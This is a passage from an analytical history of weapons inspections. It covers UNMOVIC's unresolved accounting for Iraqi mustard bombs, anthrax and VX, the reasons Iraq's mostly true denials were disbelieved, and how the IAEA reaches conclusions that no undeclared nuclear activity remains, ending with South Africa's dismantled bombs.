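Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 and had left out the bombs used from three airbases, whose records were lost during an occupation in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when it published its paper on 6 March 2003, and asked for the officer's name and whereabouts.

The figure of 6,526 is the difference between two Iraqi accounts of how many bombs pilots had dropped some fifteen years earlier. No inspector had seen those bombs in a depot, and an officer's incomplete list would produce the same number as a hidden store. UNMOVIC still could not dismiss it on grounds of age, because UNSCOM had found a purity of 94–97% in mustard from shells stored for seven years, and UNMOVIC found high purity after twelve. Bombs kept less well than shells, though, and Iraqi documents recorded many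 that had leaked.

### Anthrax: estimating what nobody recorded

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax: 20 in 1989, 8,425 in 1990 and none in 1991. An annual report from Al Hakam, the main production plant, supported the 1990 figure, and UNSCOM found the report credible. The dispute was about how much Iraq had made in other years.

UNSCOM first estimated what Iraq could have produced. The available fermenters could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the missing growth medium (the nutrients bacteria feed on) would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000. Both figures are capacities, so Iraq could have produced less.

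UNMOVIC had information, which it called credible but did not publish, that Iraq had 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the Gulf War than it had declared. Other evidence was consistent with this. Iraq had planned twelve aircraft spray tanks that would have needed over 24,000 litres to fill, and UNMOVIC judged that they were meant for anthrax. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had never made any. A senior scientist there testified that the fermenters had run in the first half of January 1991, though he couldn't say what they were making. The plant and Al Hakam together could have produced about 7,000 litres in those two weeks. That would have used 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

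All this is reasonable evidence that Iraq made more anthrax than it declared. Iraq said that 3,400 litres were left over after it filled its weapons. Adding the suspected 7,000 undeclared litres gives about 10,000, which matches UNMOVIC's estimate of how much bulk anthrax Iraq moved out of Al Hakam for safety during the war. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its bulk agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, because Iraq was expecting inspectors at the plant any day and was unlikely to have brought anthrax back there. It concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

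The argument is weakest at this last step. UNMOVIC had good reasons to doubt that Iraq destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam that summer, but they don't show that Iraq never destroyed it. If Iraq wanted to get rid of the anthrax quickly, it could have poured it out wherever it was stored. UNMOVIC allowed for a similar possibility when it asked for proof in case Iraq had destroyed the anthrax later than it declared. UNSCOM had also found live anthrax in the ground at Al Hakam, so Iraq had dumped some there, though UNSCOM could not tell how much or when.

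### VX: how much, and of what quality

UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) recounts how Iraq admitted in stages to its work on VX, a nerve agent that kills through the skin. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. Iraq said it had made 2.4 tonnes by May 1988 and discarded them that year because they had degraded. It said it had made the other 1.5 tonnes in 1990 and destroyed them in the summer of 1991.

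Documents broadly support the earlier figure, but there are almost none for 1990. Iraq explained the gap with handwritten notes that recorded spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. The notes account for the missing papers, but they also show that Iraq set out to deceive the inspectors. Iraq also offered an inventory from December 1990 as proof that it had no VX left. That inventory omits the 1.5 tonnes that Iraq said it still had at the time, so it can't prove that there wasn't more.

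The laboratory evidence was mixed. In 1998 scientists tested fragments of special warheads for UNSCOM and found chemicals left by the breakdown of VX, which Iraq said it had never put in the warheads. Iraq disputed the result. In further tests, one laboratory reported a breakdown product of nerve agents, which some experts thought might have come from a detergent, and two laboratories found none.

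UNMOVIC thought the quality of the VX mattered more than the amount. Iraq's quick production method made VX that spoiled within one to eight weeks. A slower method made a purer product that might have lasted for years if Iraq had learned to stabilise it. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities by the slower method before the Gulf War. But Iraq could not account for large amounts of the ingredients, and a group of experts estimated in 1998 that it could have produced 50 to 100 tonnes of VX, of uncertain quality, before January 1991.

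### A gap in the books and a weapon in a store

Weapons that are unaccounted for may never have existed, if somebody overestimated production. They may have been used or destroyed in battle, in a fire or in a pit that nobody recorded. They may still exist but have spoiled. Somebody could use them only if none of these is true. UNMOVIC's paper contains much of the information a careful reader would need to distinguish these possibilities.

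| Item | Size of the gap | Where the gap came from | Usable in 2003, in UNMOVIC's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial chemical bombs | 6,526 bombs | Two Iraqi accounts of the war with Iran disagree | Possibly, if filled with mustard |
| Anthrax | About 10,000 litres | Estimates from equipment, yeast extract and intelligence | Possibly, if properly stored |
| VX | No agreed figure | No records for 1990, and missing ingredients | Only if pure and stabilised |
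| Sarin-type nerve agents | Some filled rockets and bombs | Incomplete munitions records | Unlikely |
| Botulinum toxin | Perhaps as much again as the 19,000 litres declared | Iraq said it had destroyed its production records | No |

Any sarin or botulinum toxin that Iraq could not account for was by then only of historical interest, but missing mustard or anthrax might still have been usable as a weapon. Governments were less careful with the distinction. The US intelligence paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". According to openDemocracy, American and British officials frequently claimed that the UN commissions supported this view. The commissions had reported that they could not verify the destruction. UNMOVIC did come close to the stronger claim that Iraq still had anthrax, and its "strong presumption"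 was easy to quote without the reasoning behind it.

The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, noted that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no hidden store of weapons, though 10,000 litres of liquid would fill a cube only a little over two metres on a side.

### What Resolution 1441 asked for

In August 1998 Iraq told UNSCOM either to show that Iraq still had banned items or to declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, because this would have reversed the burden of proof the Council had set. The inspectors left that December.

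Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted in November 2002, kept the burden on Iraq. It offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December. The document largely repeated what Iraq had said about its old programs in 1996, and UNMOVIC found nothing significant in it about the disputed Scud missiles. Iraq also declared that it had done nothing forbidden during the four years without inspectors.

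That last statement was harder to check than the old ones because Iraq had declared no stocks or factories that inspectors could start from. UNMOVIC wrote that it had to "verify the absence" of new activity, and that it was up to Iraq to supply the information or devise other ways to create confidence. Iraq supplied the staff lists that Blix wanted, but the list for the whole chemical program had fewer than 132 names, while UNMOVIC's own database had more than 325 for the main production site alone. Iraq had also failed to properly identify the supplier for almost 500 imports of missile goods, often writing only that they came from the "local market".

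Iraq could have done much more about both of these. It could have asked former managers who had worked for them, and traced recent purchases through banks and middlemen. Its failures here deserve more weight than its failure to produce papers from 1991, which might no longer have existed.

UNMOVIC's paper of 6 March 2003, issued two weeks before the invasion, grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters and listed what Iraq could do about each one. UNMOVIC explained that such lists were meant to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the old ones. In many entries, the options were to present any remaining stocks or provide credible evidence that they had been destroyed. A government that had destroyed both its stocks and its records could do neither. UNMOVIC could have made the list more useful by stating what it would accept when the records were gone, but it acknowledged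 that it was often hard to define every acceptable solution.

### Digging for proof

During February and March 2003 Iraq tried to replace the missing records with physical evidence and witnesses. The largest effort was at the Al Aziziyah firing range, where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 R-400 aerial bombs filled with biological agents. UNSCOM had dug there in 1997 and found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others, but stopped because of the danger from unexploded munitions. Iraq then started digging again. *UN inspectors resume destroying Iraqi mustard shells, visit biological arms site* (UN News, 2003) reported that a UN biological team was at the site for the third day in a row. By 3 March Iraq had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments.

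Some fragments had a black stripe or traces of an epoxy lining, which marked the biological version, so the dig established that Iraq had destroyed biological bombs there. Inspectors could not tell how many, because the base plates, the easiest part to count, looked the same on the chemical and biological versions, and perhaps on the imported conventional bomb that Iraq had copied. They also had no reliable total to compare the count with. Iraq had changed its figure for R-400 production from 1,200 to 1,550, and photographs showed biological R-400s at an airbase in October 1991, months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all.

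At first, chemical and biological tests could not confirm what the bombs had contained. Later that year, after the invasion, UNMOVIC (2003) reported that a laboratory had identified anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them. This supported Iraq's account of what it had put in the bombs, but did not show how many bombs there had been or what had happened to the anthrax Iraq never loaded.

In February Iraq also proposed testing the soil to measure how much VX it had poured into the ground, and suggested that advanced technology could help at the anthrax site. UNMOVIC doubted that anyone could estimate the VX with a reasonable margin of error after so long. Even an exact measurement of 1.5 tonnes would only have confirmed the batch Iraq had already declared. It would not have shown whether Iraq had also made a storable kind, or what had happened to the missing ingredients. UNMOVIC was also unsure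 that investigating the anthrax site would resolve that issue. Soil tests can show that someone dumped a substance at a site, but not whether they kept more of it elsewhere.

Interviews could reveal more, since a witness may know about orders, dates and other sites. Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of eight people who, it said, had moved and destroyed the missile warheads in 1991, and of 46 engineers and scientists from the project to build Scud-type engines. But Butler had told the Council that for six years Iraq coached its personnel to tell a cover story about the launchers. If a coached witness would tell the same story whether or not it was true, his testimony has a likelihood ratio near 1 and proves almost nothing. The testimony about the vaccine plant's fermenters was stronger evidence because it contradicted the official account. UNMOVIC wanted private interviews for this reason, though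 a frightened witness may stick to the official story even when alone with an inspector.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion in March 2003, the United States and its allies sent their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group. It had about 1,400 people, far more than either UN commission, as a former UNSCOM inspector noted on openDemocracy, and no Iraqi government to obstruct it. The Group reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, apart from a small number of old chemical munitions, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Most of the gaps in Iraq's chemical weapons records therefore did not represent hidden weapons.

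The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged that Iraq had kept the expertise and equipment for research on biological agents until the invasion. But it cast doubt on one of the main allegations, that Iraq had truck-mounted biological factories. In March 2003 UNMOVIC had described governments' reports of these factories as reasonably consistent, while noting that it had no direct access to the people who had made the reports. The Iraq Survey Group traced an account of seven such units to a chemical engineer whose reliability it now considered highly questionable.

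The Group could not account for everything either. The Washington Examiner reprinted a passage from the Group's report about mobile tanks that Iraq could have converted into fermenters. Iraq made between 39 and 70 large tanks in 1990 and already had 8 smaller ones. It showed UNSCOM evidence that it had destroyed 24, which left between 23 and 54 unaccounted for. The Group established that Iraq had destroyed two more. Even with control of the country, the Group had the same difficulty determining the starting total as the inspectors before it.

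In a 2006 summary, UNMOVIC credited the inspectors with overseeing the destruction of Iraq's *declared* programs, which was the most that supervised destruction could achieve. UNMOVIC worked until 2007, when it published a history of the Iraqi programs, the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes*. Sixteen years after the supposed dumping, the glossary still lists Radwaniyah only as a "Suspected dumpsite for BW bulk agents", BW being biological weapons. If the suspicion is right, Iraq did pour away bulk agent somewhere other than Al Hakam, and UNMOVIC would have been right in 2003 to disbelieve Iraq's declaration but wrong to presume that the anthrax had survived.

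## Why was Iraq not believed when its denials were mostly true?

By 1992 Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons, so its claim to have none was close to the truth from then on. But its account of what it had made earlier, and how it had got rid of those weapons, was false until 1995 and on some points until 1998. Because inspectors could detect these lies about the past, they also doubted Iraq's claim that it had no weapons left.

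During the 2003 invasion, US-led forces captured the regime's files, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on how Iraq responded to threats, uses these files to reconstruct what Iraqi leaders thought they would gain or lose by telling the truth.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had a strong reason to seek a quick finding that it had disarmed. The Arms Control Association explains that Resolution 687 tied the lifting of economic sanctions to the disarmament terms. War and sanctions had shrunk Iraq's economy from $180 billion in 1990 to $20 billion by 1998.

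In spring 1991 Hussein Kamal (often spelled Kamel), who ran Iraq's weapons industries, argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that admitting more would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraq therefore left weapons out of its declaration, then secretly destroyed most of them along with the records. A 2004 CIA review described this as an attempt to make false statements "correct in a legalistic sense". If no undeclared weapons remained when inspectors looked, the declaration would be true. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be short.

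The inspections continued because inspectors kept finding traces of the old programs. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq then faced. Admitting more would make sanctions relief unlikely, because it would prove that earlier declarations had been false. It would also embarrass France and Russia, which wanted to ease the sanctions gradually. But if Iraq kept denying, the inspectors could not close their files, and the sanctions would stay as well.

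Iraq came to admit whatever the inspectors could already prove, and kept the secrets it thought were safe. It acknowledged a planned uranium-enrichment plant at Al-Furat and a nuclear weapons research centre at Al-Atheer after inspectors produced evidence of them. At one enrichment laboratory, its engineers stripped the building to the studs, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat". Outsiders learned from it that an Iraqi denial meant only that nobody had yet disproved it.

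The same policy led Iraq to withhold papers that would have helped it. Records of destroyed Scud fuel were missing, and UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had kept some of the fuel for hidden missiles. Iraq had no such missiles. After the war, the CIA concluded that Iraq had hidden the records because they would show that it had made its own oxidizer, one of the missile's propellants, before 1991.

Orders to cooperate also had to pass through officials who were afraid to carry them out, because they feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorized it. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a principal-agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates whose interests differ from his own and whom he cannot fully watch. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) argued in a seminar that in 2002–03 the regime had far more trouble making its subordinates cooperate than outsiders recognized, despite the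 growing threat of war. An inspector who met an evasive factory manager could not tell whether the manager was following orders or ignoring them.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts most of this account but says it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. A threat produces compliance only if its target believes that complying will end the punishment, and the chapter argues that Washington never persuaded Baghdad of that. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread." But he had kept the destruction of his weapons secret, so Washington could not have rewarded it. The complaint is more persuasive for November 1993, when Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that sanctions would end at once, but they did not.

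### Saddam's safety, and the supposed bluff against Iran

The cheater's dilemma explains Iraq's false declarations better than it explains why Iraq kept stopping inspectors at the gates in the late 1990s, when it had little left to hide. Saddam's fear for his life probably caused some of that obstruction. The security forces that guarded him had also helped to hide weapons material, so when UNSCOM began to investigate concealment in 1996, it asked to enter Republican Guard units, the security services and a guard unit beside a presidential site. Anyone who learned how these forces worked would also learn how to reach Saddam, and in September 1996 the American press reported that the CIA had spent $100 million on an operation against him.

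If Saddam kept inspectors out of some sites because he feared a coup, those refusals were weak evidence of weapons. A disarmed dictator with that fear would have turned inspectors away from his bodyguards' barracks almost as readily as one who kept anthrax there. But fear of a coup does not explain why Iraq lied before 1995 about laboratories and missile parts that had nothing to do with Saddam's protection.

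Another explanation, which became popular after the invasion, is that Saddam let Iran, Israel and his opponents at home suspect that he still had weapons so that they would not attack him. According to Debs and Monteiro, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to benefit from this ambiguity. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records and favors the simpler explanation that Iraq did not want to admit the extent of its past programs to the governments punishing it.

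The recordings fit poorly with the idea that Saddam was bluffing to keep Iran uncertain. They show him impatient for inspectors to clear him. In 1998 he told senior colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw", because he was afraid they might think he was still hiding weapons. This is not conclusive, since he may have been telling his advisers what he wanted them to believe. He may also have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without trying to create it. But if even his inner circle needed reassurance, it is easier to see why foreign analysts were unsure.

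### How old lies spoiled new evidence

Iraq at first denied having had any biological weapons program. At a recorded meeting in May 1995, Aziz proposed admitting to one so that France and Russia would have something to defend. Kamal advised against revealing that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq followed both men's advice, acknowledging the program but denying that it had put agents into weapons.

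On 7 August Kamal fled to Jordan. Within days he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for Scud missiles, a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb after the invasion of Kuwait, and a network for illicit purchases in Europe. Saddam's security staff listed what Kamal knew and whether Iraq had declared it, and Iraq then admitted all of it.

Even this disclosure involved a lie. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge research, recalled that the committee overseeing Iraq's disclosures boxed up hidden documents, videotapes and computer disks and locked them in a henhouse on Kamal's chicken farm. On 18 August a security officer hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The government could then blame Kamal, who had defected, for hiding the material. Three years later Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998), in *Presentation of the Delegation of the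 Republic of Iraq*, still told members of the Security Council that the government had learned of the hidden papers only through Kamal's defection.

The CIA later judged that the handover was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, outsiders concluded that Iraq had skilfully deceived them for four years, because the handover revealed some biological bombs, warheads and spray tanks that the UN had not known about.

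That also made earlier inspections weaker evidence. Five searches that find nothing, each with a 50% chance of detecting a program if one exists, cut a 30% suspicion to 1.3%. If the accuser then learns how much inspectors had missed and lowers its estimate of each search's chance of detection to 20%, the same five searches cut the suspicion only to 12%. Dick Cheney, the US vice president, made a similar point when he said that defections often taught more than inspections did. But he overlooked the inspectors' own evidence, which had already forced Iraq's admission of July 1995.

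Iraq had also tampered with its physical evidence by planting pieces of ordinary warheads where it said it had destroyed special ones. A 1998 UNSCOM briefing, reprinted as *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), dates the tampering to 1992. The tampering affected the evidence for 45 special warheads, and Iraq used that evidence to support its count until February 1998.

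Iraq repeatedly changed its account of one pit at Nibai, which inspectors called P3. It had not listed the pit as a destruction site. When inspectors found pieces of special warheads there in August 1997, Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 it admitted that P3 was a destruction site. In March it declared that the pit held ten chemical warheads, but inspectors found the remains of 15, most probably biological. Iraq may have lied because telling the truth about the pit before August 1995 might have exposed the biological weapons it was denying.

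Debris is normally good evidence that a state destroyed its warheads. Suppose inspectors would find debris 95% of the time if the state had destroyed them, and 10% of the time if it had kept them. Finding debris would then lower a 30% suspicion that it kept them to about 4%. But if inspectors learn that the state plants debris, and would do so 80% of the time to hide warheads it had kept, the same find lowers suspicion only to about 27%. Iraq had destroyed special warheads, but its tampering made the remains nearly useless as proof.

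Even Iraq's attempts to comply could look like guilt. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to "remove" the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented this as proof of obstruction, but a later Pentagon study found that he was wrong, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. An army clearing out leftover references to weapons it no longer had might have given the same order, so the order was probably about as likely whether or not Iraq still had the weapons. The CIA's review of its mistakes, which the National Security Archive (2012) published, blamed analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism".

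### Inspections without an end

On 2 June 1998, Al-Sahaf and colleagues complained to the Council members that UNSCOM gave no weight to its own results. They said its staff worked from a "concealment theory", which treated the failure to find weapons as a reason to search somewhere more sensitive. They also complained that UNSCOM would not treat its list of outstanding issues as finite, so Iraq could see no end to the process, and that it raised old matters late. A shortfall of several hundred mustard shells had been known since 1995, and the missile fuel had not been a priority for the first six years.

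According to the delegation, UNSCOM's concealment section had alleged that Iraq was hiding up to 25 operational missiles. Inspectors followed leads to farms, a church and a monastery, and searched presidential sites with ground-penetrating radar. Iraq said every lead from foreign intelligence services had produced nothing.

Much of this was fair. Iraq had no hidden missile force, and UNSCOM itself had already accounted for nearly all the imported missiles. Saddam had complained privately in 1995 that inspectors would close a file and then start looking for its key. UNMOVIC reopened the missile count in 2003, which suggests that he had a point.

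Iraq's complaint about foreign intelligence also had some basis. Iraq had intercepted the inspectors' supposedly secure calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israel. The memoir of UNSCOM's first head, Ekéus (2023), has a chapter called "Working with Israel". In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM and used a UN team to place spying devices in Iraq. Inspectors need tips from intelligence agencies, and accepting them is not misconduct, but what inspectors learn about a guarded building can also help someone plan an air strike or a coup. American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites the day after the inspectors left in December 1998, so even an Iraqi official with no weapons to hide had a reason to keep inspectors out.

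The delegation weakened its own case, however, by telling the Council members that material and documentary evidence fully accounted for the special warheads. Less than four months earlier, Iraq had admitted planting some of that evidence.

### Whether any proof would have been enough

Better evidence might not have changed the outcome, as the United States said openly from 1997. In March of that year Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and called for a change of government. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official American policy. Ekéus later said that his strategy depended on a credible prospect of lifting sanctions, which was politically untenable for American leaders. Saddam had already told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and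 he ended cooperation in August 1998.

Saddam may also have assumed that Washington knew the truth. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he misjudged American intentions partly because he greatly overestimated the CIA's spying. A leader who believes his accuser already knows he is innocent will see each new question as a pretext. After the war, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former inspector asked them about old material balances, because they had thought the subject was a ruse.

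Debs and Monteiro nevertheless argue that uncertainty about the evidence caused the war. In their account, Washington feared that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be immune to attack, and thought war before then would cost far less than deterring Iraq afterwards. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made officials less willing to tolerate that risk and less confident that their intelligence agencies would warn them in time. They demanded "incontrovertible evidence" of disarmament, which the inspections could not supply. North Korea had a real nuclear program, but a preventive war there looked much worse because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons.

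Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Cheney, of treating an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. Taken literally, the doctrine implies that a government acting on a 1% suspicion regards a missed program as 99 times as bad as an attack on an innocent state. If the government starts with a 30% suspicion, searches that find nothing can lower that suspicion below 1% only if fewer than about one possible program in 42 lies beyond the inspectors' reach. If it starts at 90%, the limit is about one in 900, which no inspectors could have promised in a country the size of Iraq.

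David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* gives more weight to bias. According to Debs and Monteiro's summary, Lake thinks Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs, while Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent mixed signals to several audiences. A reply to Debs and Monteiro on the Duck of Minerva blog argues that inspections can make a promise not to build weapons credible even if inspectors don't see everything. Inspections close off the cheapest places to work, so cheating costs more and a state is more likely to accept a bargain. This argument is a good answer to a government that wants a bargain.

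It is doubtful that Washington wanted to avoid war. Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) reviews twenty years of argument over whether the return of inspectors was a genuine attempt to do so. The historian Melvyn Leffler thinks it was. He argues that President George W. Bush was undecided into the autumn of 2002, accepted that disarmament might leave Saddam in power for the time being, and chose war only in January 2003. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Ahsan Butt argues that Iraq could have done nothing to avoid the war, because the United States wanted to demonstrate its power by crushing a rival.

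More documents may not settle whether the administration had already decided on war. In October 2001 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Bush that he had no doubt they needed to "deal with Saddam" at a later date. Leffler cites their correspondence as evidence that neither was rushing to war, while Butt cites it as evidence that they had already agreed on one. Stieb thinks the administration set the bar for inspections so high that it virtually guaranteed their failure. As a possible compromise, he suggests that officials were so pessimistic about Iraqi cooperation that they had in effect decided on war, even if the decision was not absolutely final.

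Bush's own remarks support the sceptics. *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes him as saying in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go. In March 2003 he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. The military timetable also worked against the inspectors, since the Pentagon told the White House that its forces could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat. The fear of weapons may still have been real. The WMD Commission, which reviewed the intelligence failure for the president, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that they were "simply wrong".

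### The evidential failure and the political one

If Iraq had declared everything in 1991, destroyed it in front of inspectors and kept the files, it might have avoided the war, if Leffler is right that Bush was still waiting for an answer in late 2002. If Mazarr or Butt is right, Bush would probably have wanted the war anyway, but would have found it harder to justify. In January 2003, MERIP's *a case for concern not a case for war* observed that American officials kept returning to the point that inspections had not verified Iraq's claims. George Tenet, who headed the CIA, later doubted that the weapons were the principal cause of the war, but called them "the public face put on it".

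Iraq therefore did lack the evidence to support its denials, and this was mostly its own fault. After 1995, more honesty could fix only part of the problem, because the documents were gone and Iraq's admissions made it look like a better liar.

Washington was mostly responsible for the political failure. It offered sanctions relief for disarmament, then withdrew the offer, and later demanded more certainty than any inspection could provide. Iraq's poor evidence does not excuse this, since the United States had said by 1997 that full compliance might not be enough.

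## How have nuclear inspectors concluded that nothing undeclared remains?

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. No inspector had watched the dismantling, and the government had finished destroying most of the program's classified documents the day before. Iraq had done much the same, yet within six months the IAEA reported no indication that any sensitive part of the South African program remained. Three of the agency's officials described the work in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). They were partly inventing the method, because until then the agency had mostly checked what states chose to declare.

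### From declared material to the whole country

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and must sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. The state must report all its nuclear material, and inspectors count and weigh what it reports, seal containers, install cameras and check that the quantities add up. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, so the agency has always had the legal authority to check whether a state's declaration was complete. In practice, however, inspectors went to agreed points in the plants the state had declared.

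Iraq and North Korea exposed the weakness of this approach. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. (Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from the natural 0.7% to a few per cent for most power stations or about 90% for a bomb.) In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but the chemistry of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. After the agency asked to visit two suspected waste stores, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

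In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Demetrius Perricos recalls IAEA staff deciding that "Correctness is not good enough". A colleague remembers a long debate in the office of Hans Blix, who then headed the agency, about whether correctness implied completeness. They decided to treat the two as separate questions.

The agency needed new legal powers to answer the second question. In May 1997 its Board of Governors approved a model *additional protocol*, whose main aim, according to the IAEA, was to allow assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. In addition to nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, the use of every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning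 cylinders that enrich uranium. A hidden bomb program would need some of these long before it had any uranium.

The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access*, meaning visits beyond the routine ones, usually at 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough at a nuclear site where they are already working. They can use these visits to check that a site holds no undeclared material or to settle a question about the state's declaration. They may not mechanically check every line of the declaration, and they normally have to ask the state for an explanation first. Outside declared locations, they can ask only to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot admit them must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means. The protocol has no challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of another.

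### Dust, photographs and invoices

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a bench or ventilation duct and sends it to a laboratory. The laboratory looks for uranium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measures how enriched they are. Plants that handle uranium shed such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all. If a plant's owner declared 5% enrichment and the laboratory finds a particle at 60%, the owner's account is incomplete.

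Finding a particle of enriched uranium doesn't tell inspectors how it got there. In 2003 they found highly enriched particles in Iran, and Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The parts had come from Pakistan. Inspectors obtained similar components from there, and by 2005 the comparison supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Iran could not have shown this alone, because the supporting evidence was in Pakistan.

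Satellite images show new roofs, fences and disturbed earth, but very little of what happens indoors. The images are dated, which is how inspectors found that some of the destruction dates Iraq gave were false. Trade data are useful because they come from the other party to a sale. States with a protocol report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, the agency can ask the importer to confirm them, and some governments and companies report suspicious orders to it. Supplier records allowed UNSCOM to account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles. But smugglers don't report their sales, and equipment that a state makes itself leaves no foreign sales record.

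The agency's analysts then compare all their information on a country. They check whether the uranium it mines matches the uranium it declares, whether its scientists publish work missing from its declaration, and whether a guarded new building has a plausible purpose. They also map the ways the country could get material for a bomb and look for signs of each.

These sources fail for different reasons, so comparing them should reduce the share of programs that no search would find. In the earlier example, that share kept suspicion from falling below 7.9%. Nobody has measured the size of this reduction. The IAEA plans its checks on declared material around set detection probabilities, but it publishes no comparable figure for finding a hidden plant.

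### What the broader conclusion states

*Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2014 Belfer Center chapter by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, sets out what the agency says about each state that qualifies. The agency reports two findings: it saw no sign that anyone had diverted declared material from peaceful use, and no sign that the state had undeclared material or was doing undeclared nuclear work. It concludes "on this basis" that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

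The two findings support the conclusion only if inspectors would probably have found anything undeclared that existed. The agency tries to ensure this by withholding the conclusion where it can't look properly. For 2024, according to the IAEA, it drew no conclusion at all for 15 states that had an old form of the *small quantities protocol*, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explained in 2025 that the old text did not even require these states to send an initial report. Hardly anyone suspects most of them, but finding no indications means little when inspectors have no initial list of nuclear material and can't check.

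That year 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion. For another 61, the agency could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. In 2025, 75 states again received the broader conclusion and 63 evaluations were unfinished, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

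The agency has no fixed schedule for reaching the conclusion, and the wait varies widely. Japan's protocol took effect at the end of 1999, and Japan first received the conclusion for 2003. South Africa waited eight years after its protocol took effect, and Morocco, the newest holder in 2024, waited about thirteen. Inspectors have more history to check in a country with many old facilities, but a small country may also wait a long time if it is slow to answer questions.

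The agency draws this conclusion anew each year, so a state can also lose it through no fault of its own. Ukraine no longer receives it, which the EEAS attributed to conditions outside Ukraine's control that keep inspectors from some of its declared material. The agency found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern.

### South Africa's bombs and its first declaration

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining, and redirected it towards building a small deterrent force in 1974. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the history. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state nuclear body, made highly enriched uranium in a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. From the early 1980s the state arms company, ARMSCOR, built the weapons at a complex called the Circle, about 15 kilometres away. When the government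 stopped production in November 1989, it had six complete devices and parts of a seventh.

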